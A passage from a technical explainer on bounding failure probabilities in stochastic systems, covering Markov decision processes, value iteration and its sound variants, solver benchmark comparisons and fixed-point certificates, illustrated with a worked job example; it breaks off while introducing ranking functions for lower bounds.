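# Bounding the probability of failure in stochastic systems: probabilistic model checking, barrier certificates and statistical model checking

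## What is a bound on failure probability, and what does it assume?

A bound on failure probability is a limit, backed by a proof or by statistics, on the chance that a system with random behaviour ever reaches a bad state. The randomness can come from hardware that wears out, radio messages that get lost, or protocols that make random choices by design. Engineering cannot remove the chance of failure altogether, so technical standards for safety-critical equipment rely on *safety integrity levels*, which are acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and somebody has to show that a product stays within them. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) sorts about 400 papers that apply one method for showing this, to subjects including airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railway infrastructure. In the airbag study, analysts checked two designs against the relevant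 safety standards and identified what caused the violations.

Three families of methods produce these bounds. Probabilistic model checking builds a finite model of the system and computes the probability from it. Barrier certificates, which come from control theory, bound the probability with a single function of the state, even when there are infinitely many states. Statistical model checking simulates the system many times and estimates the probability from the results. All three use the same few definitions.

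### Markov chains and the probability of a run

The simplest model of a random system is a *Markov chain*, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. They depend only on that state and not on how the system reached it, which is called the Markov property. A modeller can still account for history by including it in the state. For example, a machine that has been repaired once can have a different state from one that has never been repaired.

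A *run* is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, possibly without end. The probability of a finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A single infinite run usually has probability zero, so the theory assigns probabilities to sets of runs. All the infinite runs that begin with the same finite stretch form a *cylinder set*, which has the probability of that stretch. These values uniquely determine the probability of every set of runs that can be built from cylinder sets. A textbook chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, also titled *Probabilistic Model Checking*, presents this construction.

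Failure is one such set. The modeller marks certain states as the *unsafe set* $U$, and the *failure probability* is the probability of the set of runs that enter $U$. Sorting those runs by the moment of first entry turns it into a sum:

$$\Pr(\text{reach } U)=\sum_{s_0 s_1\cdots s_n} P(s_0,s_1)\,P(s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1},s_n)$$

Here $P(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$, and the sum runs over all finite paths that start in the initial state $s_0$ and first reach $U$ at $s_n$.

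The lecture notes for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, contain an example small enough to work out by hand. A sender moves to a state "try". At each step from there, the message gets through with probability 0.98, the sender stays in "try" with probability 0.01, and sending fails with probability 0.01. After a failure, the sender moves to a state "fail" and then starts again from the beginning. The probability of succeeding without any failure is 0.98 + 0.01 · 0.98 + 0.01 · 0.01 · 0.98 + …, which is 98/99. With "fail" as the unsafe set, the failure probability is therefore 1/99, or about 0.0101. A run that enters "fail" counts as a failure even if a later attempt succeeds.

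That figure includes failures at any time, so its *horizon*, the number of steps over which failure counts, is infinite. With a horizon of two steps, one to reach "try" and one to leave it, the failure probability is 0.01. Lengthening the horizon can raise this probability but never lower it. The difference is small for the sender, but for systems that never finish, the choice of horizon determines whether a bound is useful. A pump with a one-in-a-million probability of breaking in each hour of service will eventually break with probability 1, but its probability of breaking within 1,000 hours is about 0.001.

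### Choices, policies and the worst case

Nobody can responsibly assign a probability to some events, such as an operator pressing a given button or an attacker trying a given trick. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) assigns no probabilities to such events. Instead, in each state something outside the model picks an action from a finite list, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A Markov chain is an MDP with only one action in each state. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace the idea of an MDP to a problem Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A machine ages, produces defective items and sometimes breaks down, all at random, and its owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it and order new parts.

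A *policy* (also called a "scheduler", "strategy" or "adversary") is a rule that picks the action in each state. It may depend on the whole history of the run and may choose actions at random. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with a single failure probability, whereas an MDP without a fixed policy has a range of failure probabilities.

Consider a job with four states: working, degraded, failed and done. It starts in "working". The states "done" and "failed" are final, and "failed" is the unsafe set. In each of the other two states there is a choice of two actions, with these probabilities for the next state:

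| State | Action | done | working | degraded | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | fast | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| working | careful | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| degraded | repair | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| degraded | push on | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The "fast" action usually finishes the job in one step but can also make it fail in that step. The "careful" action never causes failure directly, but it often leaves the job unfinished, and each further round risks degradation again. Over two steps, the failure probability is highest under a policy of working fast and pushing on, at 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.4 = 0.052, and lowest under a policy of working carefully and repairing, at 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005. The range is harder to find over an infinite horizon, because a job can move between "working" and "degraded" any number of times.

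The *worst-case failure probability* is the top of the range. Written out, it is

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\max}(\text{reach } U)=\sup_{\sigma}\,\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{reach } U),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all policies and the supremum is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If the worst case is at most 0.05, then every policy keeps the failure probability at or below 0.05. It makes no difference whether the choices come from a competent engineer, from a faulty scheduler or from an attacker who watches the entire run and picks each action to do the most harm. This is why people who must vouch for a system they do not fully control ask for the maximum.

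The maximum failure probability over all policies can be pessimistic, because the policy that attains it may be one that nobody would follow. An analyst who knows the actual policy can compute the probability for that policy alone and will often get a much lower number, but the result is guaranteed only for that policy.

There are infinitely many policies once memory and random choices are allowed, but finding the maximum failure probability over an infinite horizon doesn't require checking them all. By a classical result, in a finite MDP some policy that looks only at the present state and never chooses at random attains the maximum. The job example has four policies of this kind, from two choices in each of two states, and the highest failure probability among them is a bound for every policy. With a finite horizon, a policy may also need to count steps to attain the maximum. Kwiatkowska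 and colleagues show this with a robot on a grid of six squares. Its best chance of reaching a goal is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three. The policy that achieves 0.99 picks "east" in a certain square if the robot arrives there after one step, and "west" if it arrives after two, when too little time remains for the better route.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish verification, which checks whether a property holds "regardless of any adversarial behaviour", from synthesis, which looks for a policy that makes the property hold. For synthesis, the relevant end of the range is the minimum, the lowest failure probability that any controller could achieve. If the minimum exceeds the permitted level, no policy can make the design meet the requirement.

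### Where the methods come from

The verification of random systems began with programs that toss coins. Randomisation makes some algorithms faster and solves some problems in distributed computing that no deterministic program can, such as getting identical processors to agree on a common bit when one of them may crash. It also makes programs hard to reason about. Sharir, Pnueli and Hart, in *Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, treated such a program as a Markov process and gave a general method for proving its properties by hand. Others looked for algorithms to do the checking, and during the 1980s they settled on a strict standard for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side and a scheduler decides which one moves. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, states that the program had to meet its specification with probability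 1 "even under a worst-case scenario". The maximum over policies comes from this requirement. The standard did not allow for systems that may fail occasionally.

The logic PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) supplied that room. It appeared for Markov chains in 1994 and for MDPs a year later, and it gives a precise way to write down a bound. For the job example one could write

$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F\ \textit{failed}\,]$$

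The formula $P_{\le 0.05}[F\ \textit{failed}]$ means that the probability that the job ever fails is at most 0.05, with $F$ standing for "eventually". Adding a step limit gives a finite-horizon bound, so $P_{\le 0.05}[F^{\le 100}\,\textit{failed}]$ concerns failure within 100 steps. In an MDP, the formula is true only if the bound holds under every policy. When it is false, a model checker can produce a policy that violates the bound as a by-product of the calculation. The query $P_{\max=?}[F\ \textit{failed}]$ gives the maximum failure probability over all policies. Formulas can also be nested to express requirements such as "within 100 steps the system must, with probability 1, reach a state from which the chance of ever failing is below one in a billion".

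Barrier certificates developed separately, in control engineering. Control engineers work with positions, speeds and temperatures, which vary continuously, so an algorithm has no finite list of states to check. They had long proved that systems are stable without solving the equations of motion, by using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system moves. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, adapted the idea to safety, using a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given initial set. Under random disturbances, a system usually fails this test because some sequence of disturbances will drive it into the unsafe region. Prajna therefore bounded the probability of reaching that region, using a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value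 is never above its present value. A journal version, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), became the standard reference. Newer work such as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) still starts from its theorem.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose an analyst reports a failure probability of 0.01 for some model. How much that figure is worth depends on the method behind it.

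A probabilistic model checker can return the value as an exact fraction, or two numbers that provably enclose it. If the enclosure runs from 0.0099 to 0.0101, the reader knows that the model fails about one time in a hundred, and not much less often. Exact results take a lot of computation, though. In *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report on a 2020 competition among nine tools, with separate tracks for different strengths of guarantee. Only one tool, Storm, entered the track for exact results. Four entered the track that required a relative error of at most one in a million every time. The organisers chose correctness as the theme because most tools' default algorithm could stop too early and return a wrong value.

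A barrier certificate gives a proved upper bound. A bound of 0.01 means that the failure probability of the model is 0.01 or less, and it could be a thousand times less. This is often enough for certification, since standards require only that the risk stay below some level. It is a poor basis for comparing two designs, because the one with the lower bound may be the one for which the analyst found a better function. A failed search for a certificate also does not show that a system is dangerous. Many papers state the same result as a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which is 1 minus the upper bound on failure.

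Simulation gives an estimate with a confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if it returns an interval of a stated width that contains the true value with at least a stated probability, typically 0.95. The chance that an unlucky sample makes the analysis wrong is separate from the chance that the system fails. At a confidence of 0.95, as many as one interval in twenty may miss the true value, and one cannot tell from an interval alone whether it has missed. Many existing tools produce intervals that miss more often than their stated confidence allows. Simulation also needs a fixed policy, because one cannot draw a random run from an MDP while its choices are still open.

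All of these guarantees are about the model, so they don't cover errors in the model itself. If real repairs fail one time in five but the rate in the model is one in ten, the bound can be wrong even if the proof is correct. The same is true if the model leaves out a state or an action. A lecture in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* warns that verification of this type is "only as good as the model of the system". The model also needs transition probabilities, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call it a restrictive assumption that these must be precisely known. They are often estimated from data and carry statistical error, and according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the best policy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in them.

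## How does a model checker compute the worst-case probability of failure?

A probabilistic model checker builds the set of states from a written description of the system, searches that set as a graph to find the states whose failure probability is 0 or 1, and then solves a system of equations for the rest. Three standard algorithms can solve these equations. All three are correct in theory, but their implementations can return badly wrong answers.

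### From a description to equations

Modellers usually describe a system in a language such as Modest, JANI or PRISM's own, rather than listing its states by hand. A model in such a language consists of variables and commands that change them with stated probabilities. The model checker starts at the initial state, applies every command available there, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The job example from the previous section needs one variable with four values. Ten such jobs running side by side have up to 4¹⁰ states, just over a million, and this growth often limits the method. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, tried to enlarge several benchmark models until the numerical stage took more than a second, but the models filled the computer's memory first.

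The graph search uses only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It finds the states from which no policy can reach the unsafe set, which have a worst-case failure probability of 0. It can also find the states from which some policy reaches the unsafe set with probability 1, which have the value 1. In the job example, "done" has the value 0 and "failed" has the value 1, so only the values of "working" and "degraded" remain to be computed.

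Write $x_s$ for the worst-case failure probability from state $s$. For every state that the graph search has not settled, these numbers satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$x_s=\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \sum_{t} P(s,a,t)\,x_t$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$, and $P(s,a,t)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $t$. Each action offers an average of the values of the next states, and the worst case is the largest of these averages. With $w$ for "working" and $d$ for "degraded", the job example gives two equations:

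$$x_w=\max(0.02+0.08\,x_d,\ \ 0.25\,x_w+0.05\,x_d)$$

$$x_d=\max(0.10+0.90\,x_w,\ \ 0.40)$$

The options are working fast or carefully in the first equation, and repairing or pushing on in the second. Replacing each maximum with a minimum gives the equations for the best case.

### Three ways to solve the equations

*Value iteration* starts with 0 for every unsettled state and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the job example, the first round gives "working" the value 0.02, from working fast, and "degraded" the value 0.4, from pushing on. In the second round, "working" rises to 0.052, the two-step maximum from the previous section, while working carefully would give 0.25 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.025. "Degraded" stays at 0.4, because repairing gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.118. A third round changes nothing, so the worst-case failure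 probability over an infinite horizon is 0.052, and the policy that attains it works fast and then pushes on.

After $k$ rounds, the values are the worst-case probabilities of failing within $k$ steps, so value iteration gives exact finite-horizon probabilities in a number of rounds known in advance. With an infinite horizon, it may never reach the exact value. For the best case in the job example, the value of "working" is 0, 0.005, 0.00625 and 0.0068 in the first four rounds. It approaches 1/141 (about 0.0071), the failure probability of working carefully and repairing. It never reaches this limit, because the job can go back to "working" any number of times.

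*Policy iteration* starts from any policy and computes its failure probabilities by solving linear equations. It then switches each state to the action with the highest failure probability, given those values, and repeats both steps until no state switches. Suppose it starts from working carefully and repairing, with 0.0071 for "working" and 0.106 for "degraded". Working fast would give 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.106 = 0.0285 and pushing on would give 0.4, so both states switch. The new policy has the values 0.052 and 0.4, and the algorithm stops because no further switch raises either of them. It always terminates, since each round of switches raises the failure probability and there are finitely many policies that depend only on the present state, although their number is exponential in the number of states.

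*Linear programming* replaces each maximum with a set of inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s x_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s\ \ge\ \sum_t P(s,a,t)\,x_t \ \text{ for every unsettled state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

with $x_s=1$ on the unsafe set, $x_s=0$ for the states that cannot reach it, and every other $x_s$ between 0 and 1. It may look odd to minimise when the goal is a maximum. The inequalities force each $x_s$ to be at least as large as what any action offers, and the smallest numbers that satisfy them all are the worst-case probabilities. The job example has four inequalities, one for each action, and their smallest solution is again 0.052 and 0.4.

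Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee of the three methods because it can solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model, whereas value iteration and policy iteration can need exponentially many steps. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) nevertheless calls value iteration "the method of choice in most modern tools". Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, attribute its popularity to its simplicity and low memory use. Unlike linear programming, it also works on compressed representations of very large state spaces.

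### Failures that depend on history

Some failures cannot be identified from a single state. Suppose the owner of the job cares most about failures that follow a second degradation, because by then there has been a warning. The state "failed" does not record how often the job degraded, so we add an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the run one state at a time and tracks the information needed to check the property. Here it tracks whether the job has degraded 0, 1, or at least 2 times.

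The model checker then builds the *product* of the MDP and the automaton, whose states are pairs such as ("working", 1). The new unsafe set contains just the pair ("failed", 2), and the question is once more about reaching a set of states. The equations are easy to solve by working backwards:

- In ("degraded", 2), pushing on fails with probability 0.4.
- In ("working", 1), working fast gives 0.08 · 0.4 = 0.032.
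- In ("degraded", 1), only repairing can lead to a second degradation, and it gives 0.9 · 0.032 = 0.0288.
- In ("working", 0), where the job starts, working fast gives 0.08 · 0.0288, or about 0.0023.

The worst policy repairs after the first degradation and continues without repairing after the second. This policy needs memory in the original MDP, but in the product it depends only on the current pair.

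For a property written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events with operators such as "eventually" and "always", the model checker builds the automaton itself. The automaton has to be deterministic so that the product contains no choices that the system lacks. LTL can also express properties that no finite part of a run can decide, such as "the machine returns to service again and again for ever". Whether a run satisfies such a property depends on the states it keeps visiting. An *end component* is a group of states in which some policy can keep the system for ever, and under any policy a run settles into one with probability 1. The model checker therefore looks for end components of the product in which a policy can satisfy the property, and computes the maximum probability of reaching one. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the complexity is doubly exponential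 in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the MDP.

### Why small changes do not mean a small error

Value iteration may never settle, so a program needs a rule for when to stop. Traditionally, it stops once no value changes by more than a small threshold in a round, typically one in a million. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that this threshold has, in general, "no formal relation whatsoever" to the error in the result. The changes may be small because the values are almost right, or because the model takes a long time to reach an outcome.

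In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP for which the correct answer is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. The values rise from 0, so stopping early always gives a result that is too low. When that result is a failure probability, the system looks safer than it is.

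This difficulty is less serious in fields such as reinforcement learning, which usually *discount* the future. Each step multiplies a reward by a factor below 1, so every round of value iteration shrinks the error by at least that factor, and a small change between rounds guarantees a small error. A safety analysis over an infinite horizon has no such factor, because a late failure counts as much as an early one. Chatterjee and colleagues give a bound for this case that holds once end components have been removed. With $n$ states and a smallest transition probability of $\delta$, each block of $n$ rounds multiplies the error by at most $1-\delta^n$. For 20 states and $\delta = 1/2$, this factor is about 0.999999. Value iteration does converge exponentially slowly on some simple Markov chains.

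*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how much this matters in practice. It presents a family of MDPs, $M_n$, that is hard for every algorithm. From a starting state 0, the system enters one of two chains of states with equal probability. One chain ends at the target state and the other at a dead end. In each chain, the action "move" advances one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to state 0. The action "jump" ends the run immediately, reaching the target or the dead end with equal probability.

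Jumping reaches the target with probability 1/2, but the true maximum is 2/3. A policy attains it by moving in every state except the last one before the dead end, where it jumps. Nearly all attempts then lead back to state 0, but the rest are twice as likely to end in the target as in the dead end. Value iteration finds 1/2 almost at once. The improvement from moving appears first near the target, then spreads back one state per round, halving each time. With $n=20$ it is below one in a million when it reaches state 0, so the program stops. Storm and mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset, both returned 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum, whose true value is 1/3.

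Linear programming solvers fail on the same models, although the method is exact in theory. Most of them use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to about 16 digits, and accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a set tolerance. On $M_n$, the wrong answer 1/2 violates the constraint for state 0 by only $2^{-(n+1)}$. At $n=19$, this falls below 10⁻⁶, the default tolerance of the commercial solver Gurobi. Hartmanns and colleagues found that Gurobi's answers were correct only up to $n=18$ with this tolerance, and up to $n=28$ with 10⁻⁹, the strictest it accepts. HiGHS, an open-source solver, had the same limits at equal tolerances. For every tolerance, there is some $n$ at which the answer is wrong.

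Policy iteration in Storm was correct only up to $n=20$, because by default it computes the values of each policy approximately. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that such errors can grow. Their example has a state with two actions: $a$ succeeds with probability 0.1, and $b$ succeeds with probability 0.5 but takes very long. Each try of $b$ ends the run with a small probability $\delta$ and otherwise returns to the same state. If the current policy picks $a$, a single try of $b$ looks better by only $0.4\,\delta$. An error of that size in the computed values can make the algorithm miss the improvement and stop at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The final answer can therefore be wrong by 0.4 even if the solver is accurate to one in a million for every policy.

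### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration*, which Haddad and Monmege proposed, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and rises, while the other starts from 1 for all unsettled states and falls. The true value always lies between the two, so the gap limits the error, and the algorithm can stop once the gap is small enough. In the job example the two runs meet after three rounds:

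| Round | "working" from below | "working" from above | "degraded" from below | "degraded" from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

End components can prevent the two runs from meeting. Suppose "working" had a third action, "wait", which leaves the job unchanged. Waiting never causes failure, so the worst case is still 0.052. But the Bellman equation for "working" now includes $x_w$ itself among the options, and every number from 0.052 to 1 satisfies it. The run from above starts at 1 and stays there. The true value is the smallest solution (the *least fixed point* of the Bellman operator), whereas iteration from above converges to the largest.

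The usual fix is to *collapse* each end component by merging its states into one and keeping only the actions that can lead out of it. This preserves the worst-case probability because a policy can steer between any two states of the component with probability 1, so all of them have the same value. In the example, collapsing removes "wait". Afterwards the Bellman equation has only one solution. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) point out in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that collapsing does not work in games, where a second player makes some of the choices with the opposite aim. The states of an end component can have different values in a game, so an algorithm has to lower the upper bounds inside the component step by step.

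Interval iteration is sound but can be very slow. On the five-state MDP with the answer 0.75, PRISM and Storm each needed about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen therefore developed *sound value iteration*, which estimates how much of the probability is still missing. For a Markov chain, let $r_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the unsafe set from $s$ within $k$ steps, and let $q_k(s)$ be the probability that the run is still among the unsettled states after $k$ steps. Take the unsettled state with the highest failure probability, $h$. A run from there either fails within $k$ steps, or reaches a safe outcome, or is in some unsettled state whose value is at most $h$. Hence $h \le r_k + q_k h$, which rearranges to $h \le r_k/(1-q_k)$. The algorithm does not know which state has the highest value, so it takes the largest of these ratios over all unsettled states as its upper limit $u_k$.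 By the same argument the smallest ratio is a lower limit $\ell_k$, and for every state

$$r_k(s)+q_k(s)\,\ell_k\ \le\ \Pr(\text{reach } U \text{ from } s)\ \le\ r_k(s)+q_k(s)\,u_k.$$

Azeem and colleagues compare sound value iteration with interval iteration on an example with a single unsettled state, which returns to itself with probability 0.98 and otherwise leads to the target or to a dead end, with probability 0.01 each. Interval iteration needs 682 rounds to get within one in a million of the answer, while sound value iteration needs one because 0.01/(1 − 0.98) gives exactly 0.5. In an MDP, sound value iteration also has to track how far the upper limit can fall before a different action becomes optimal. On 130 benchmark problems, its average speed-up over interval iteration was about 20%, far less than in the small examples.

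*Optimistic value iteration*, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, builds on the fact that ordinary value iteration usually gets close to the right answer, but without a guarantee. The algorithm runs value iteration with the traditional stopping rule, raises all the values slightly and applies the Bellman operator once to the raised values. If none of them goes up, they are valid upper bounds, because larger inputs to the Bellman operator never give smaller outputs. Value iteration from 0 starts below the raised values, so it stays below them in every round, and so does its limit, which is the true probability.

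In the job example, raising 0.052 and 0.4 by a tenth gives 0.0572 and 0.44. Applying the operator once lowers them to 0.0552 and 0.4, which proves that the worst case from "working" is at most 0.0572. Anyone can repeat this check without knowing how the numbers were found, which makes them a certificate. If the check fails, the algorithm continues value iteration with a smaller threshold and tries again. In theory it may never stop, but it finished on all 94 benchmark problems that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried, and in most cases it took less than 1.5 times as long as ordinary value iteration.

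The original pen-and-paper proofs for these three algorithms assume exact arithmetic. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report a small omission in the published pseudocode of sound value iteration that causes a problem on only one of the 78 models in a standard collection. They wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, from the mathematics down to low-level code. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so they remain valid despite rounding errors. It runs inside mcsta at a speed comparable to that of other tools.

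### How the algorithms compare in practice

Hartmanns and colleagues compared all these algorithms on 80 varied benchmark problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor too hard to solve. Each run had a 15-minute limit, and an answer counted as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value. They ran ordinary value iteration in both tools and tried ten linear programming solvers with default settings. The second column below gives the largest $n$ for which each solver's answer on $M_n$ was correct to within 0.01.

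| Method | Correct on $M_n$ up to | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration (Storm) | – | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration (mcsta) | – | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Gurobi (Storm) | 18 | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | 18 | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | 22 | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Mosek | 22 | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| CPLEX | 18 | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| Glop | 25 | 19 | 0 | 61 |
| SoPlex | 34 | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| SoPlex, exact arithmetic | – | 10 | 0 | 70 |
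| GLPK | 24 | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| lp_solve | 28 | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| Z3, exact arithmetic | – | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Ordinary value iteration produced an answer to nearly every question, but between 6% and 9% of its answers were wrong. Linear programming was much slower, despite its better theoretical guarantee. In a separate experiment that varied the tolerance, Gurobi gave nine wrong answers at 10⁻³, one at its default of 10⁻⁶ and none at 10⁻⁹. HiGHS gave eight wrong answers at 10⁻³ and none at 10⁻⁶, but two at 10⁻⁷, so a stricter tolerance does not always reduce errors.

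The sound variants lose little performance by comparison. In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems, and none of the three sound variants gave a wrong answer. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave two wrong answers, interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration gave 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components, so an algorithm proven sound can still give wrong answers if it is implemented incorrectly.

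Exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors but takes longer. An exact form of value iteration solved only 25 problems. Exact policy iteration solved 50 when it split the model into *strongly connected components*, groups of states that can all reach one another, and handled them one at a time, working backwards from the end of the model. It solved even more when it also took its first policy from a quick run of value iteration.

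The ranking also depends on the models. On 200 MDPs from a runtime monitoring project, value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming, and many of its answers were wrong. These MDPs contain many transitions back to the initial state, as $M_n$ does. Storing the states in a random order also made value iteration two to eight times slower. A newer variant by Chatterjee and colleagues, which guesses the values of some states and checks whether each guess is too high or too low, was fastest on 86 of 474 benchmark problems. An older variant was fastest on 83, and on the rest the methods differed little or all finished almost immediately.

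Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best for every model and that value iteration, preferably the optimistic kind, is a sensible default. They recommend that anyone stuck on a particular model try about four configurations, since the fastest is often much faster than the default.

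## Can the result be checked without trusting the program that produced it?

A model checker can give a wrong answer because of programming bugs, unsound algorithms and shortcuts, rounding errors, or faults in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*). People who have to vouch for a system can avoid relying on all this code if the model checker returns evidence with its answer and a much simpler program checks that evidence.

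### Proving the program or checking the answer

The alternative is to prove the whole solver correct, as Kohlen and colleagues did for interval iteration. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) did this for four algorithms that maximise discounted rewards, including value iteration and policy iteration. They wrote about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle and corrected a mistake in a textbook proof.

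The verified programs were slow when they used exact fractions, which get longer with every round. The best of these programs solved 27 of 47 planning problems with an infinite horizon. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz then used a fast, unverified floating-point program for the iterations and a verified program only for one last exact round. This combination solved up to 40 of the problems, with the same formal guarantee.

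A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer with a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program, the checker, can verify. However complicated the search for the answer is, a bug in it may waste time or produce a certificate that the checker rejects, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false bound. Competitions for SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true, already use formally verified checkers.

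A small change in the last exact round is enough to verify discounted rewards, but failure probabilities over an infinite horizon need a different test.

### The fixed point rule

Let $F$ be a function that turns one list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another list of the same length. Write $x\le y$ if every entry of $x$ is at most the matching entry of $y$. The function is *monotone* if $x\le y$ always implies $F(x)\le F(y)$. The Knaster–Tarski theorem states that a monotone $F$ has a least fixed point, and that

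$$\operatorname{lfp} F=\inf\{x : F(x)\le x\}.$$

Let $m$ be the infimum on the right, and take any $x$ with $F(x)\le x$. Since $m\le x$, monotonicity gives $F(m)\le F(x)\le x$. This holds for every such $x$, so $F(m)\le m$. Applying $F$ to both sides gives $F(F(m))\le F(m)$, so $F(m)$ is in the set and $m\le F(m)$. Hence $F(m)=m$. Every other fixed point is also in the set, so none is smaller than $m$.

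Write $B$ for the Bellman operator, extended to return 1 for every unsafe state. It is monotone, and its least fixed point is the list of worst-case failure probabilities, so the theorem gives a rule for upper bounds:

$$B(x)\le x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\max}_s(\text{reach } U)\le x_s\ \text{ for every state } s.$$

Any list of numbers that the Bellman operator does not increase is a certificate, whether it came from a sound algorithm, an unsound one or a guess. Optimistic value iteration uses this rule to decide when to stop, and barrier certificates apply a similar inequality to continuous systems.

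For the job example, suppose an untrusted program reports 0.06 for "working", 0.4 for "degraded", 1 for "failed" and 0 for "done". One application of the operator checks all four:

| State | Reported value | Options | Result of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.06 | fast: 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.4 = 0.052; careful: 0.25 · 0.06 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.035 | 0.052 |
| degraded | 0.4 | repair: 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.06 = 0.154; push on: 0.4 | 0.4 |
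| failed | 1 | – | 1 |
| done | 0 | stays in "done" | 0 |

No value has gone up, so the worst-case failure probability from "working" is at most 0.06. This bound holds for every policy, including those with memory or random choices, although the check used each action only once.

If the program had reported 0.05 for "working", the operator would have returned 0.052 and the check would have correctly failed. But the check can also fail when every bound is true. Suppose the program reports 0.06 for "working" and 0.6 for "degraded". Both are true upper bounds, but working fast now gives 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.6 = 0.068, which is more than 0.06. To pass, each bound must be at least as large as the value the operator computes from the reported bounds. The exact failure probabilities always pass, so every true upper bound has some certificate.

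The checker for upper bounds can ignore end components, although a search algorithm may have to collapse them. If the job also has the action "wait" from the previous section, the certificate with 0.06 still passes, because waiting only adds another option with value 0.06 to those over which the maximum is taken.

### Lower bounds need evidence of progress

Showing that a design violates its limit, or that an upper bound is close to the true value, requires a lower bound. Reversing the inequality to $x\le B(x)$ does not provide one, because it only guarantees that $x$ is below the *greatest* fixed point, not necessarily the least.

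A single state is enough for a counterexample. Suppose a machine is in a state "idle" and returns to it with probability 1 at every step, so its failure probability is 0. If a program reports 1, applying the Bellman operator gives 1 · 1 = 1, and the reversed inequality holds even though the bound is off by 1, the largest possible error.

Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out with a *ranking function* $r$, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. Unsafe states may have rank 0. In a Markov chain, every other state must satisfy

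$$r(s)\ \ge\ 1+\min_{t:\,P(s,t)>0} r(t).$$

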